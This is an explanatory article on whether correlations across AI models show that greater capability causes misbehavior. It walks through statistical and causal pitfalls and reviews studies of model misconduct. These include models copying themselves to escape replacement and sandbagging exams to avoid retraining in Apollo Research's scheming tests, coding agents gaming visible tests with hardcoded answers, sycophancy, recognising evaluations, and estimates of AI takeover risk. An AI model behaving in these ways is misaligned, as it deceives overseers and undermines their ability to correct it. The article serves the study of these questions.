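# Can correlations across AI models show that capability drives misbehavior?

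## Capability, misbehavior and what a correlation across models shows

Researchers who want to know whether more capable AI models behave worse often start with a cross-model correlation, in which each data point is one model. They test the skills of a dozen to a few dozen models, record how often each one deceives, cheats or does something else its developers or users do not want, and plot misbehavior against skill. Many readers conclude that capability drives misbehavior if the points rise from left to right, or that it reduces misbehavior if the points fall.

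Published correlations between capability and misbehavior disagree. *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2025) reported that more capable models schemed more on average. Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the model's developers or users would not approve of. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that among coding agents, stronger models did less reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the job the score is meant to measure. In *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), general capability had almost no relation to how often the twelve models tested chose a forbidden tool under pressure. These studies measured different behaviors in different models, so each result could be correct for its own data, but they cannot all support one general statement about capability.

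Whether capability drives misbehavior affects what to expect from the next model, which will probably be more capable than the last. If capability itself makes models misbehave, people should expect the next one to behave worse unless its developer prevents it, and good conduct in today's models is weak evidence that later models will behave well. If capability improves conduct, the smaller, cheaper models that companies run in bulk become the greater concern. If it does neither, a capability benchmark score doesn't help predict behavior, and it is more useful to look at how the developer trained the model.

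According to Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act, systemic risks "should be understood to increase with model capabilities and model reach". That could hold even if models' inclinations never changed, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The EU's code of practice treats inclination as a separate matter. It has developers examine what their models tend to do as well as what they can do, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University.

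### How developers make a language model

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that encode no skill. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text. This stage uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Post-training shapes skills and conduct together. A model that practices thousands of programming tasks gets better at programming, and it may also learn whether faking a result earns a reward.

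*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole training process for six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest, with 375 billion weights, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained in a middle stage on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully chosen text. From the resulting model, the team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning. It then merged the specialists' weights into a single model and trained that model on demonstrations. Each stage started from the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, from the previous stage. The team released 380 checkpoints.

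Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a "student" model that learns by imitating a more powerful "teacher", and notes that some researchers have produced highly capable students from as few as 1,000 of the teacher's examples. The teacher can be another company's closed model. Because the student imitates the teacher's outputs, it can pick up the teacher's habits as well as its skills.

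Most models therefore have close relatives. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their training recipe. Four of the six K2-Horizon models learned from the same 22 trillion tokens, yet all six would appear as separate dots on a scatter plot. The six models differ in post-training as well as size. The K2 Team adjusted post-training to suit each model's capability and reports that the recipes differ most at this stage. Models in some other families are even more closely related. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes training a model with 2 billion weights from scratch, growing a 5-billion model from its checkpoint, then growing a 9-billion model from that one and a 120-billion model from the 9-billion one. All four belong to one lineage, the chain of models, weights and data from which a model descends.

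### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is how well a model can do tasks when it tries. Researchers usually summarize it with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a given way when it is able to and has the chance.

Suppose someone asks a model for a spreadsheet formula that converts dates from one format to another, and supplies ten dates with their correct conversions as a check. The model could cheat with a formula that recognizes those ten dates and returns ten stored answers. The formula would pass the check and fail on the eleventh date. Asked outright for a fake of this sort, the model writes one immediately, so it is able to cheat. Given the ordinary request a hundred times, it writes a real conversion every time, so it does not seem inclined to. (A hundred clean attempts do not rule out a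 propensity of one or two percent.)

A misbehavior score is the measured rate of an unwanted behavior on a given evaluation. If a second model hands over the fake formula in 30 of its 100 attempts, its misbehavior score on this test is 30%. The score is evidence about propensity but differs from it, since a model too weak to come up with the trick would score zero whatever its propensity.

Capability and propensity also differ in how they affect performance. More capability always helps with a task, or at least does not hurt, but Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a propensity can be too strong or too weak. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes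 the third. Both choices are worth less on average than the second, even though the arithmetic is easy for the models. The researchers deliberately wrote easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect propensity more than lack of capability.

### Three correlations from five invented models

The table lists five invented models. Capability is a benchmark score out of 100, misbehavior is the percentage of test scenarios in which the model cheated, and the last column shows the number of months since the first release.

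| Model | Capability | Misbehavior (%) | Release month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| D | 70 | 16 | 12 |
| E | 80 | 48 | 20 |

On a scatter plot with capability along the bottom and misbehavior up the side, models A to D form a low, nearly level row. Model E is alone in the upper right corner.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). With $x$ for capability, $y$ for misbehavior and bars for averages, the formula is

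$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Average capability is 60, and the five models differ from it by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 points. Average misbehavior is 20%, and the same models, in order, differ from it by −10, −6, −8, −4 and 28 percentage points. Multiplying each model's two differences and adding the products gives 780. The squared differences add up to 1,000 for each measure, so the correlation is 780/1,000, or 0.78.

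Model E accounts for 560 of that 780. Without it, the Pearson correlation changes little, to 0.80, but the slope of the best-fitting line falls from 0.78 percentage points of extra misbehavior per point of capability to 0.16. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, so it can be strong even when the effect is very small.

The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models. The analyst replaces each number with its rank and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. The models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 by misbehavior, which gives a correlation of 0.90. The result is the same whether model E cheated in 48% of scenarios or 17%. The Spearman correlation suits relationships that rise steadily but not in a straight line, and it keeps one extreme model from dominating, but it ignores how large the differences are.

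A partial correlation measures how two quantities go together after the analyst has removed what a third can account for. Here the third is release month. The analyst fits a straight line that predicts capability from release month and keeps only what is left over, meaning how far each model lies above or below the prediction. The same step for misbehavior gives a second set of leftovers, and the partial correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets. Model B is 10 points less capable than its release month predicts and cheats 6 points less, which fits the idea that capability and cheating go together. Model D is about 6 points more capable than predicted and cheats almost 8 points less, which does not. There is a shortcut from the three ordinary correlations, where $t$ is release month:

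$$r_{xy\cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}} = \frac{0.78 - 0.921 \times 0.851}{\sqrt{(1-0.921^2)(1-0.851^2)}} \approx -0.02$$

The correlation of 0.78 between capability and misbehavior disappears after controlling for release month. This doesn't show that capability has no effect in these five models, because the calculation leaves very little variation to learn from. Capability and release month have a correlation of 0.92, so only about 15% of the variation in capability remains after accounting for release month. Nearly all of that 15% comes from models B, C and D.

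### Uncertainty and confounders

Five models would be weak evidence even without the problem with dates. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that, over many repetitions of a study, would capture the true value 95% of the time. The true value here is the correlation across an unlimited number of models like these five. For a Pearson correlation of 0.78 from five models, the standard calculation gives an interval from about −0.33 to 0.98, and even that treats the five as unrelated to one another. The data are compatible with anything from a mild negative correlation to a nearly perfect positive one. *Raiders of the Lost Correlation*, a guide for medical researchers, notes that medicine often labels any correlation above 0.7 "very strong". The toy result meets that standard even though its interval includes zero, so the label can mislead when it is reported without the interval.

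The 95% is how often, over many studies, the procedure gives a range that contains the true value. People often misread it as the probability that this particular range does. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, found that a high proportion of respondents overstated how certain the interval was to contain the true value.

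A larger sample narrows the interval but does not remove the bias from confounders. A confounder is something that affects both capability and misbehavior, and so can make them correlate without either causing the other. For example, every developer might move over two years toward reinforcement learning on programming tasks with automatic graders. Benchmark scores would rise because the models get more practice, and cheating would rise because some graders reward it. A plot of old and new models together would then slope upward even if capability had no influence on cheating. The bias can also run in the other direction. If developers get better at training honesty over the same two years, the newest models will be both the most capable and the best behaved, and capability will appear to have improved behavior when the honesty training did. A partial correlation can help only with confounders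 that the analyst has thought of and measured.

### The order of checks

An analyst can apply the same checks in the same order to any such plot, whether it appears to show that capability makes models behave worse, better or no differently. The early checks need little more than a careful reading of the study, and if a plot fails them, the later statistical checks are hardly worth running.

1. State the claim: which capability, which behavior, and what would have to happen to misbehavior if someone changed capability and nothing else.
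2. Check that the misbehavior score is not a capability score in disguise.
3. Count the independent models, since siblings and students of one teacher repeat much of the same evidence.
4. Compute the uncertainty from that count instead of from the number of dots.
5. Compare models within each developer, then compare the developers' averages.
6. Correct for shared ancestry, with methods that biologists worked out for related species.
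7. Separate capability from release date, as far as the data allow.
8. Turn to a stronger design, in which researchers change capability within one lineage and hold the rest of the recipe as fixed as they can.

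## Deciding what "capability drives misbehavior" means

Someone who says that capability drives misbehavior may be making any of four claims:

- More capable models will misbehave more, whatever the cause. This is a forecast.
- Capability lets a model carry out misbehavior that it was already disposed to.
- The training that raises capability also changes what the model is disposed to do.
- Capability makes each act of misbehavior more harmful, without making such acts more frequent.

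Apart from the forecast, the claims are easy to confuse because the changes they describe can cause the same damage. Suppose a coding agent gets 10,000 tasks a month on which it could cheat. It tries on 2% of them, half of the attempts work, and each success costs the customer $50, for a monthly loss of $5,000. A more capable successor would double the loss if all its attempts worked, if it tried on 4% of tasks, or if each success cost $100. A misbehavior score that counts successful cheating would double in the first two cases but stay the same in the third.

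### What data would support each claim

An analyst can check the forecast by fitting a line to models released before some date, then predicting the scores of later models before anyone tests them. The forecast can succeed whatever the cause of the correlation, even if the only cause is that developers keep using graders that reward cheating. If they fix the graders, the forecast can fail, and the analyst could not have foreseen this from the old data. A correlation can therefore support the forecast without supporting any claim about training or dispositions, but only while developers keep making models the same way.

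*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers gave models a record of misaligned actions to continue, as if they had taken those actions themselves. Claude 4.5 Haiku avoided continuing them about 91% of the time, compared with about 76% for the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Release date predicted the results better than size did. The researchers say the likely reason is that Haiku had more recent safety training.

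Testing the claim that capability supplies the means for misbehavior requires counting attempts as well as successes. If the claim is right, weaker models try about as often as stronger ones but fail more. A more direct test is to give a weak model the difficult part, such as a working exploit, and see whether its rate of misbehavior rises to the stronger model's. Models with similar means can still behave differently. In the simulated crimes of *VirtualCrime* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 executed each turn almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity to do more harm than the task called for.

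Capability can also help a model behave well. An agent that can complete a task has less reason to fake it. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that stronger coding agents rely less on brittle shortcuts because they are better at working out the intent behind a specification.

To show that training changes dispositions, researchers need to choose a behavior so easy that every model could do it, and measure it before and after the training. For example, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks, which the researchers had not deliberately made easy to cheat on, raised the rate of lying on a separate benchmark, MASK. Lying takes little skill, so better programming is unlikely to explain the increase.

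Testing the claim about harm requires recording the number of acts and the damage per act separately. A plot of misbehavior rates cannot settle it. *PropensityBench* found a near-zero correlation between capability and choosing a forbidden tool, but the damage that each forbidden choice could do might still rise greatly with capability.

### Training recipes and their effects

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a precise way to state such claims. A training recipe, written $\psi$, is everything about training that a developer controls, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. A treatment $a$ is a change to the recipe. An outcome $y$ is any property of the resulting model that someone cares about. Each recipe has two potential outcomes: $y(a)$, the result with the change, and $y(\emptyset)$, the result without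 it. The effect of the treatment is the average difference between them:

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

We compare averages because two runs of the same recipe can turn out differently. Suppose the treatment is doubling the amount of reinforcement learning and the outcome is a misbehavior score. If models average 12% with the extra training and 9% without it, the effect for that recipe is 3 percentage points. Nobody can afford to train enough copies of the largest models to measure this effect directly, so researchers rely on approximations.

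In these terms, a benchmark score is an outcome, just as a misbehavior score is. A developer can raise capability only indirectly, by adding weights, data or training. A scatter plot of capability against misbehavior therefore relates two outcomes of the same training recipe. To draw a causal conclusion, an analyst has to say which change to the recipe they mean or explain why it doesn't matter which change is made.

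König and colleagues sort the ways a study can fail into four types of validity, adapted from the social sciences. Statistical validity concerns whether an estimate from a finite sample is reliable, which is doubtful with two dozen models. Internal validity concerns whether the estimate reflects a causal effect. External validity concerns whether the effect holds for the recipe of interest, such as whether a result from small open models carries over to the largest commercial ones. Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and outcome in the study match the ones in the research question. König and colleagues apply construct validity to substitutions, such as fine-tuning a finished model instead of changing its pretraining. They don't address whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests, which anyone plotting capability against misbehavior also has to ask.

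A study of public models is observational because the analyst did not choose how each model was trained. König and colleagues regard internal validity as the main weakness of such studies, and their leading example is confounding by calendar time. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but over the same years developers also tuned their training data toward the benchmark tasks, so an analyst may credit the architecture with gains that came from the data.

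The exchangeability assumption would rule this out. It requires that the models that got a treatment would not have differed systematically from the others without it. Analysts cannot test this with observational data alone, so they need an experiment or outside knowledge of how developers made their choices. Statistical adjustment often cannot replace either of these, because many developers keep the data mix secret and some do not disclose the number of weights.

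*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how large the resulting error can be. Laboratories decide how much data and computing power to use after seeing, in smaller experiments, how good their algorithms are. Outsiders see the data and computing power but not all of the algorithms' quality. In Whitfill's simulation, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden part of quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much hidden quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume. Developers could distort a misbehavior plot in a similar way if they respond to bad behavior in private tests by adding safety training that outsiders don't know about.

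The same treatment can also have different effects in different model families. If extra reinforcement learning raised misbehavior by 6 points at one developer and lowered it by 6 at another, an analyst who pooled the two would find no effect, which would be wrong for both. König and colleagues write that pooling families gives a larger sample, but the average may not fit the training recipe someone wants to know about.

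### A causal diagram for the scatter plot

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. The table gives one plausible diagram for a capability–misbehavior plot.

| Variable | Arrows to | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data, post-training effort, capability | Confounder |
| Release date | Data, post-training effort, capability | Confounder |
| Data | Capability, misbehavior score | Confounder |
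| Post-training effort | Capability, misbehavior score | Confounder, with exceptions |
| Capability | Evaluation awareness, misbehavior score | Suspected cause |
| Evaluation awareness | Misbehavior score | Mediator |
| Misbehavior score | None | Outcome |

The developer and the date affect capability partly through the computing budget. Apart from that, they affect misbehavior only through the data and post-training. If the diagram is right, an analyst with good measures of data and post-training could therefore ignore developer and date. Such measures rarely exist, so in practice analysts have to use developer and date as proxies.

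Post-training effort is not always a confounder. A developer that finds its newly pretrained model unusually capable may put more effort into safety training. That effort is then partly a consequence of capability, and the analyst has to decide whether "the effect of capability" includes the developer's reaction to it. If the claim is instead that training changes dispositions, post-training is the suspected cause, and adjusting for it would remove the effect the analyst is looking for.

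A mediator is a step on the path from cause to outcome. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is a likely mediator because a more capable model may recognize tests more often and behave better as a result. The evidence that capability increases awareness is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well a simple classifier could tell tests from ordinary use by reading a model's internal activity, and found that the classifier did better on larger models across 15 models from four families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) criticizes the earlier study for typically covering only one or two sizes per family, and finds no simple upward trend within families.

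An analyst who wants the total effect of capability on the misbehavior score should not adjust for a mediator, because the adjustment removes part of that effect. This mistake can make an effect look larger, although many researchers assume it only makes an effect look smaller. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated data on education and breast cancer. In the simulation, more education raised the risk of cancer by 2 percentage points overall. It also made women less likely to smoke, and smoking raised the risk. Adjusting for smoking increased the estimate to 13 points, because it removed the path by which education was protective. When the mediated path is the stronger of two opposing paths, the adjustment can reverse the sign of the estimate.

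The same arithmetic applies to models. Suppose ten extra points of capability directly raise misbehavior by 3 percentage points, but also lower measured misbehavior by 4 because the model spots the test more often. The total effect on measured misbehavior is −1, and the effect after adjusting for awareness is +3. Predicting next year's test results requires the total effect. The adjusted effect is closer to what someone needs if they are worried about how models behave when they don't suspect a test, but estimating it requires further assumptions, including that nothing unmeasured affects both awareness and misbehavior.

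### How release decisions create a correlation

A collider is a variable that two others both affect. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, adjusting for a collider can cause bias, whereas a confounder can cause bias if the analyst doesn't adjust for it. Restricting a sample based on a variable counts as adjusting for it. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The tosses are independent, but a listener who hears the bell and sees tails on one coin knows that the other shows heads.

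Releases can work like the bell. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that developers are likely to release a new model when it does well, and König and colleagues treat the decision to publish as a collider. The table lists nine invented candidate models whose capability and misbehavior are uncorrelated. The last three columns show which candidates are released under three different rules.

| Capability | Misbehavior (%) | Capable or well behaved | Capable and well behaved | Stricter for capable models |
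|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 40 | 30 | No | No | Yes |
| 40 | 50 | No | No | Yes |
| 60 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 50 | No | No | No |
| 80 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80 | 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 80 | 50 | Yes | No | No |
| Correlation among released models | | 0.56 | 0 | −0.50 |

Every column starts with the same nine candidates. Under the "or" rule, the developer releases a model that scores 80 on capability or misbehaves in only 10% of tests. The weaker models released are all well behaved, so capability appears to increase misbehavior. Under the "and" rule, a model needs at least 60 on capability and at most 30% misbehavior. This rule sets a separate cutoff for each measure and leaves the correlation at zero. Under the last rule, the developer allows up to 50% misbehavior from the weakest models, 30% from the middling ones and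 10% from the strongest, so capability appears to reduce misbehavior.

Mild selection would bias the correlation much less. Munafò and colleagues simulated studies that recruited about 500,000 people from a population of 9 million, where two traits affected who joined. They looked at a genetic score that correlated at 0.3 with one trait and was unrelated to the other. Under the strongest selection they tried, none of 100 simulated studies gave a 95% confidence interval that included the true value of zero, but the average slope was only −0.008. With thirty models instead of half a million people, sampling noise would hide a bias that small. Selection by release matters for a capability–misbehavior plot if the release rules are strict, as they are in the table.

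It also matters less for a forecast. A customer choosing among the released models in the "or" column would find more misbehavior among the more capable ones, and this would continue as long as developers kept the rule. But the correlation gives no reason to think that making one of those models more capable would change how it behaves.

### Different ways to raise capability

More parameters, more data and more reinforcement learning can each raise a model's benchmark score, but they may affect its behavior differently. Epidemiologists have debated a similar problem with obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman's argument that exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently even when they produce the same weight loss. They consider "the effect of obesity" too vague to estimate until someone specifies the intervention.

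In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2015), the UCLA computer scientist Judea Pearl disagrees. He argues that obesity has effects of its own, which do not depend on how a person became obese, even if no doctor can change weight and nothing else. He points out that nobody can change the pressure in a tire without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of gas, yet it still makes sense to speak of the effect of tire pressure on how bumpy a ride is. If Pearl is right, it also makes sense to ask about the effect of capability itself, though finding that effect is a separate problem.

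*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* describes a practical test. Researchers randomly assign people to several treatments that reduce weight in different ways. If health improves by similar amounts under all of them, the weight loss is probably responsible. A similar test for language models could raise capability in several ways and check whether misbehavior changes by a similar amount per point of capability gained.

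The results so far are inconsistent. Much of the evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that sycophancy rose by 19.8% as Google's PaLM model grew from 8 billion to 62 billion weights, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. *Perturbation Probing* (2026), however, found that larger models resisted sycophancy more among five Qwen models of 2 to 14 billion weights. Those models came from three generations of post-training, so they differed in more than size.

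Training stages have mixed effects too. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each major stage. Supervised fine-tuning made SmolLM3 agree with users' opinions more often (92%, up from 71%) but abandon correct answers less often when users pushed back (53%, down from 66%). The later stages further reduced how often SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers, to 43%, but increased how often OLMo 3 did so, from 61% to 68%.

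The choice of test also affects the answer. Yang and colleagues found that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed OLMo 3's scores by only a few points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used a different measure on the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 and found that sycophantic agreement more than doubled at that stage.

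*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of two families, in scenarios that pressured agents to meet a performance target. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the larger model was unsafe in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one had been safe. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one had failed, and worse in only 1.2%.

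The correlation between capability and misbehavior can change sign even within a single kind of training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, put the same 11 models through the same reinforcement learning in three settings. They rewarded the models for satisfying simulated users, half of whom could be pleased with harmful or one-sided answers. They then measured how much more the models exploited those users than the others. The Spearman correlation between initial capability and exploitation was −0.63 for life coaching, 0.90 for advice from a general chatbot and 0.76 for political discussion. The life-coaching data alone would suggest that capability protects against this kind of misbehavior.

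These comparisons involve too many differences to rule out an effect of capability itself, but they make it unsafe to assume that the slope measured for one way of increasing capability will hold for another. Experiments that change one factor within a single model family can test this more directly.

### Redwood Research's argument from mechanism

Some people expect risk to grow with capability for reasons that do not depend on correlations across models. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives three. First, more capable models are more likely to become misaligned enough to deceive and work against their developers unnoticed, because they can do more reasoning that people cannot read and because their skills will increasingly come from reinforcement learning on long tasks. Second, people will use them more, give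 them more access and check their work less. Third, a model needs considerable skill to sabotage research, escape its developer's control or gain power after escaping.

The post's author roughly estimates the risk for a developer that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. AIs that triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The estimate is 5% for AIs that speed up research tenfold and 25% for AIs that are only just able to automate it fully. The author calls these numbers very uncertain. They are guesses about total risk, which depends on models' access and abilities as well as their dispositions, so the risk could rise even if dispositions stayed the same.

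A correlation between capability and test misbehavior bears only on the part of Redwood Research's account about misalignment. It would be most useful if it distinguished between sources of capability. If models that gained their skills through long-task reinforcement learning misbehaved more than equally capable models that did not, that would support the account in a way that an overall correlation with capability cannot. If misbehavior fell as capability rose, the result would be harder to interpret, since models that had learned to hide misbehavior would produce the same pattern. If misbehavior did not change with capability among today's models, that would count only a little against the account, because its author expects the risk to climb fastest when AIs can replace a large share of human intellectual work.

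## Checking that the misbehavior score is not a capability score

A misbehavior score can reflect a model's skill as well as its inclinations. Correlating such a score with capability partly correlates capability with itself. For example, copying files to a forbidden server takes several correct steps in a row. A weak model that tries but gets a step wrong scores as safe, just like a model that never tried.

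In the simplest case, the rate of misbehavior that researchers observe is a product of two probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that the model is":

$$P(\text{observed}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{inclined} \mid \text{able})$$

Suppose every model is inclined to misbehave in 30% of the scenarios where it can. A model that can misbehave in 20% of scenarios gets a score of 6%, and a model that can misbehave in 90% gets 27%. The second score is more than four times the first, even though both models are equally inclined to misbehave.

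Strong models can also score too low, because they may recognize a test and behave well for that reason. The table uses four invented models with the same 30% inclination to misbehave. The last column assumes that a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test.

| Able to misbehave (%) | Recognizes the test (%) | Score if no model recognized tests (%) | Actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
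| 50 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| 70 | 40 | 21 | 12.6 |
| 90 | 80 | 27 | 5.4 |

The actual score rises, levels off and then falls. An analyst who tested only the first three models would conclude that capability makes models behave worse, and one who tested only the last three would probably conclude the opposite.

Some scores also reward evasiveness. If a benchmark counts every answer except a lie as honest, a model can score well by dodging the question or by giving an answer too muddled to classify.

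### Apollo Research's scheming tests

Apollo Research found in 2025 that more capable models scheme more on average. It based this finding on a set of tests from December 2024. In one test, a model with a goal learns that its developers plan to replace it and has the chance to copy itself to another server. In another, a model can sandbag (deliberately do badly) on an exam to avoid training that would remove the skill the exam measures.

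Apollo Research tested models in three settings. In the first, the prompt included a goal and a statement that nothing else mattered. The second included the goal without that statement. The third, which Apollo used only for the sandbagging test, included no goal. The researchers compared newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with an older model from the same developer. More capable models schemed more on average in both settings with a goal. Results on single tasks varied widely, and in several cases a more capable model schemed significantly less on some tasks and significantly more on others.

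Apollo Research originally meant these tests to measure capability. It expected a forceful enough goal to override a model's own inclinations, so that the result would depend only on whether the model could work out that scheming would help. The researchers now think the tests mix capability and inclination in a way that is hard to separate. If one model schemes 70% of the time under the strongest prompt and another 30%, they are not confident that the first is better at scheming, since a difference in inclination could explain the whole gap. Inclination can change without a new generation of models. The released Claude Opus 4 schemed about half as often as an earlier checkpoint when the prompt applied no pressure. Other researchers still treat the suite as a capability test, and *Instrumental Choices* (2026) lists it as one in a table of earlier work.

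Apollo Research considers only the setting where the prompt gives no goal a clean measure of propensity. Even there, a positive result is more informative than a zero. A model that sandbags in this setting must be following a tendency from its training, but one that doesn't may either lack that tendency or have failed to recognize that a high exam score would lead to losing the skill.

The average increase could therefore come from ability alone. After reading the transcripts, Apollo Research had the impression that more capable models pursue all kinds of goals more strategically, which fits that explanation. The reversals on single tasks fit it less well, because more capable models rarely lose the ability to do something. Where they schemed less, either their inclinations or how they interpreted the scenario had probably changed.

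### When models recognize the test

Models in Apollo Research's tests regularly checked the sizes of the files they were copying. The files supposedly containing a successor's weights were originally far too small, and models concluded that the scenario was implausible. The researchers had to fix the file sizes. In a brief check, the researchers found that models said they were being tested and acted on that belief in less than 1% of cases. But OpenAI does not publish its models' full reasoning, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

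Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to make tests more realistic. In Petri, one model, the auditor, tests another by inventing a scenario and playing the user. Anthropic added a classifier that made the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and revised the instructions from which the auditor builds its scenarios. Together, the changes reduced Claude models' mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3%.

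Rates of misbehavior stayed broadly similar for most of the ten models tested, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some models missed the opportunity to misbehave, which came later in the revised scenarios and was surrounded by routine material. A more realistic test can therefore require more skill, and a weak model may score as safe because it overlooked the opportunity.

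Researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing models' awareness of the test reliably increased misbehavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. It also cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. The OpenAI and Apollo finding and the Knecht finding could both hold, since a model can mention a test in passing without changing its plan.

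This makes it hard to correct a score for awareness after the fact. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how often a model mentions a test unprompted and how well it can tell tests from real use when asked directly. The model may not use that second ability during the misbehavior test. Neither measure shows how often the model would have misbehaved if it had taken the scenario for real, which an analyst would need to know to correct the score. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

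### Conduct and competence in SpecBench

In *SpecBench*, where stronger coding agents did less reward hacking, some of what counts as misbehavior may be a lack of skill. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. Each came with a written specification and a set of visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. The measure of reward hacking is the gap between the two pass rates:

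$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The average gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell as models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The visible pass rates were high and nearly identical for all models, so almost all the variation in the gap came from the hidden tests. If every agent passes 98% of the visible tests, the gap is 98 minus the hidden pass rate. The correlation then shows only that stronger models write programs that pass more hidden tests, which we would expect from better programmers whether or not they are less inclined to misbehave.

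Zhao and colleagues argue that the gap reflects gaming, because the hidden tests add no requirements and a program that met the specification would pass both sets. But an agent can fail to meet a specification without choosing to ignore it, and their own examples include both cases. On one task, an agent asked to write a C compiler instead stored the correct outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. On another, agents wrote a database in which each command worked alone but the commands could not share information. That program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, and the researchers say this was not deliberate reward hacking.

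Deliberate exploits were rare, and the extra failures of weaker models were mostly of the database kind. Even the fake compiler was only partly the model's doing. The same run also produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program controlling the agent selected the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

In an experiment that helps separate skill from conduct, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, so that agents could see what the hidden tests would require. On the database task the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9, which suggests that the agent had the skill but had not been using it. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. They conclude that some combinations are hard to implement.

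They also ran a different set of tests on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under constant human supervision. Its gap was 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, which nobody had tested it on during development. Some agents produced compilers that did not work at all and had a gap of zero, the same as a perfect compiler.

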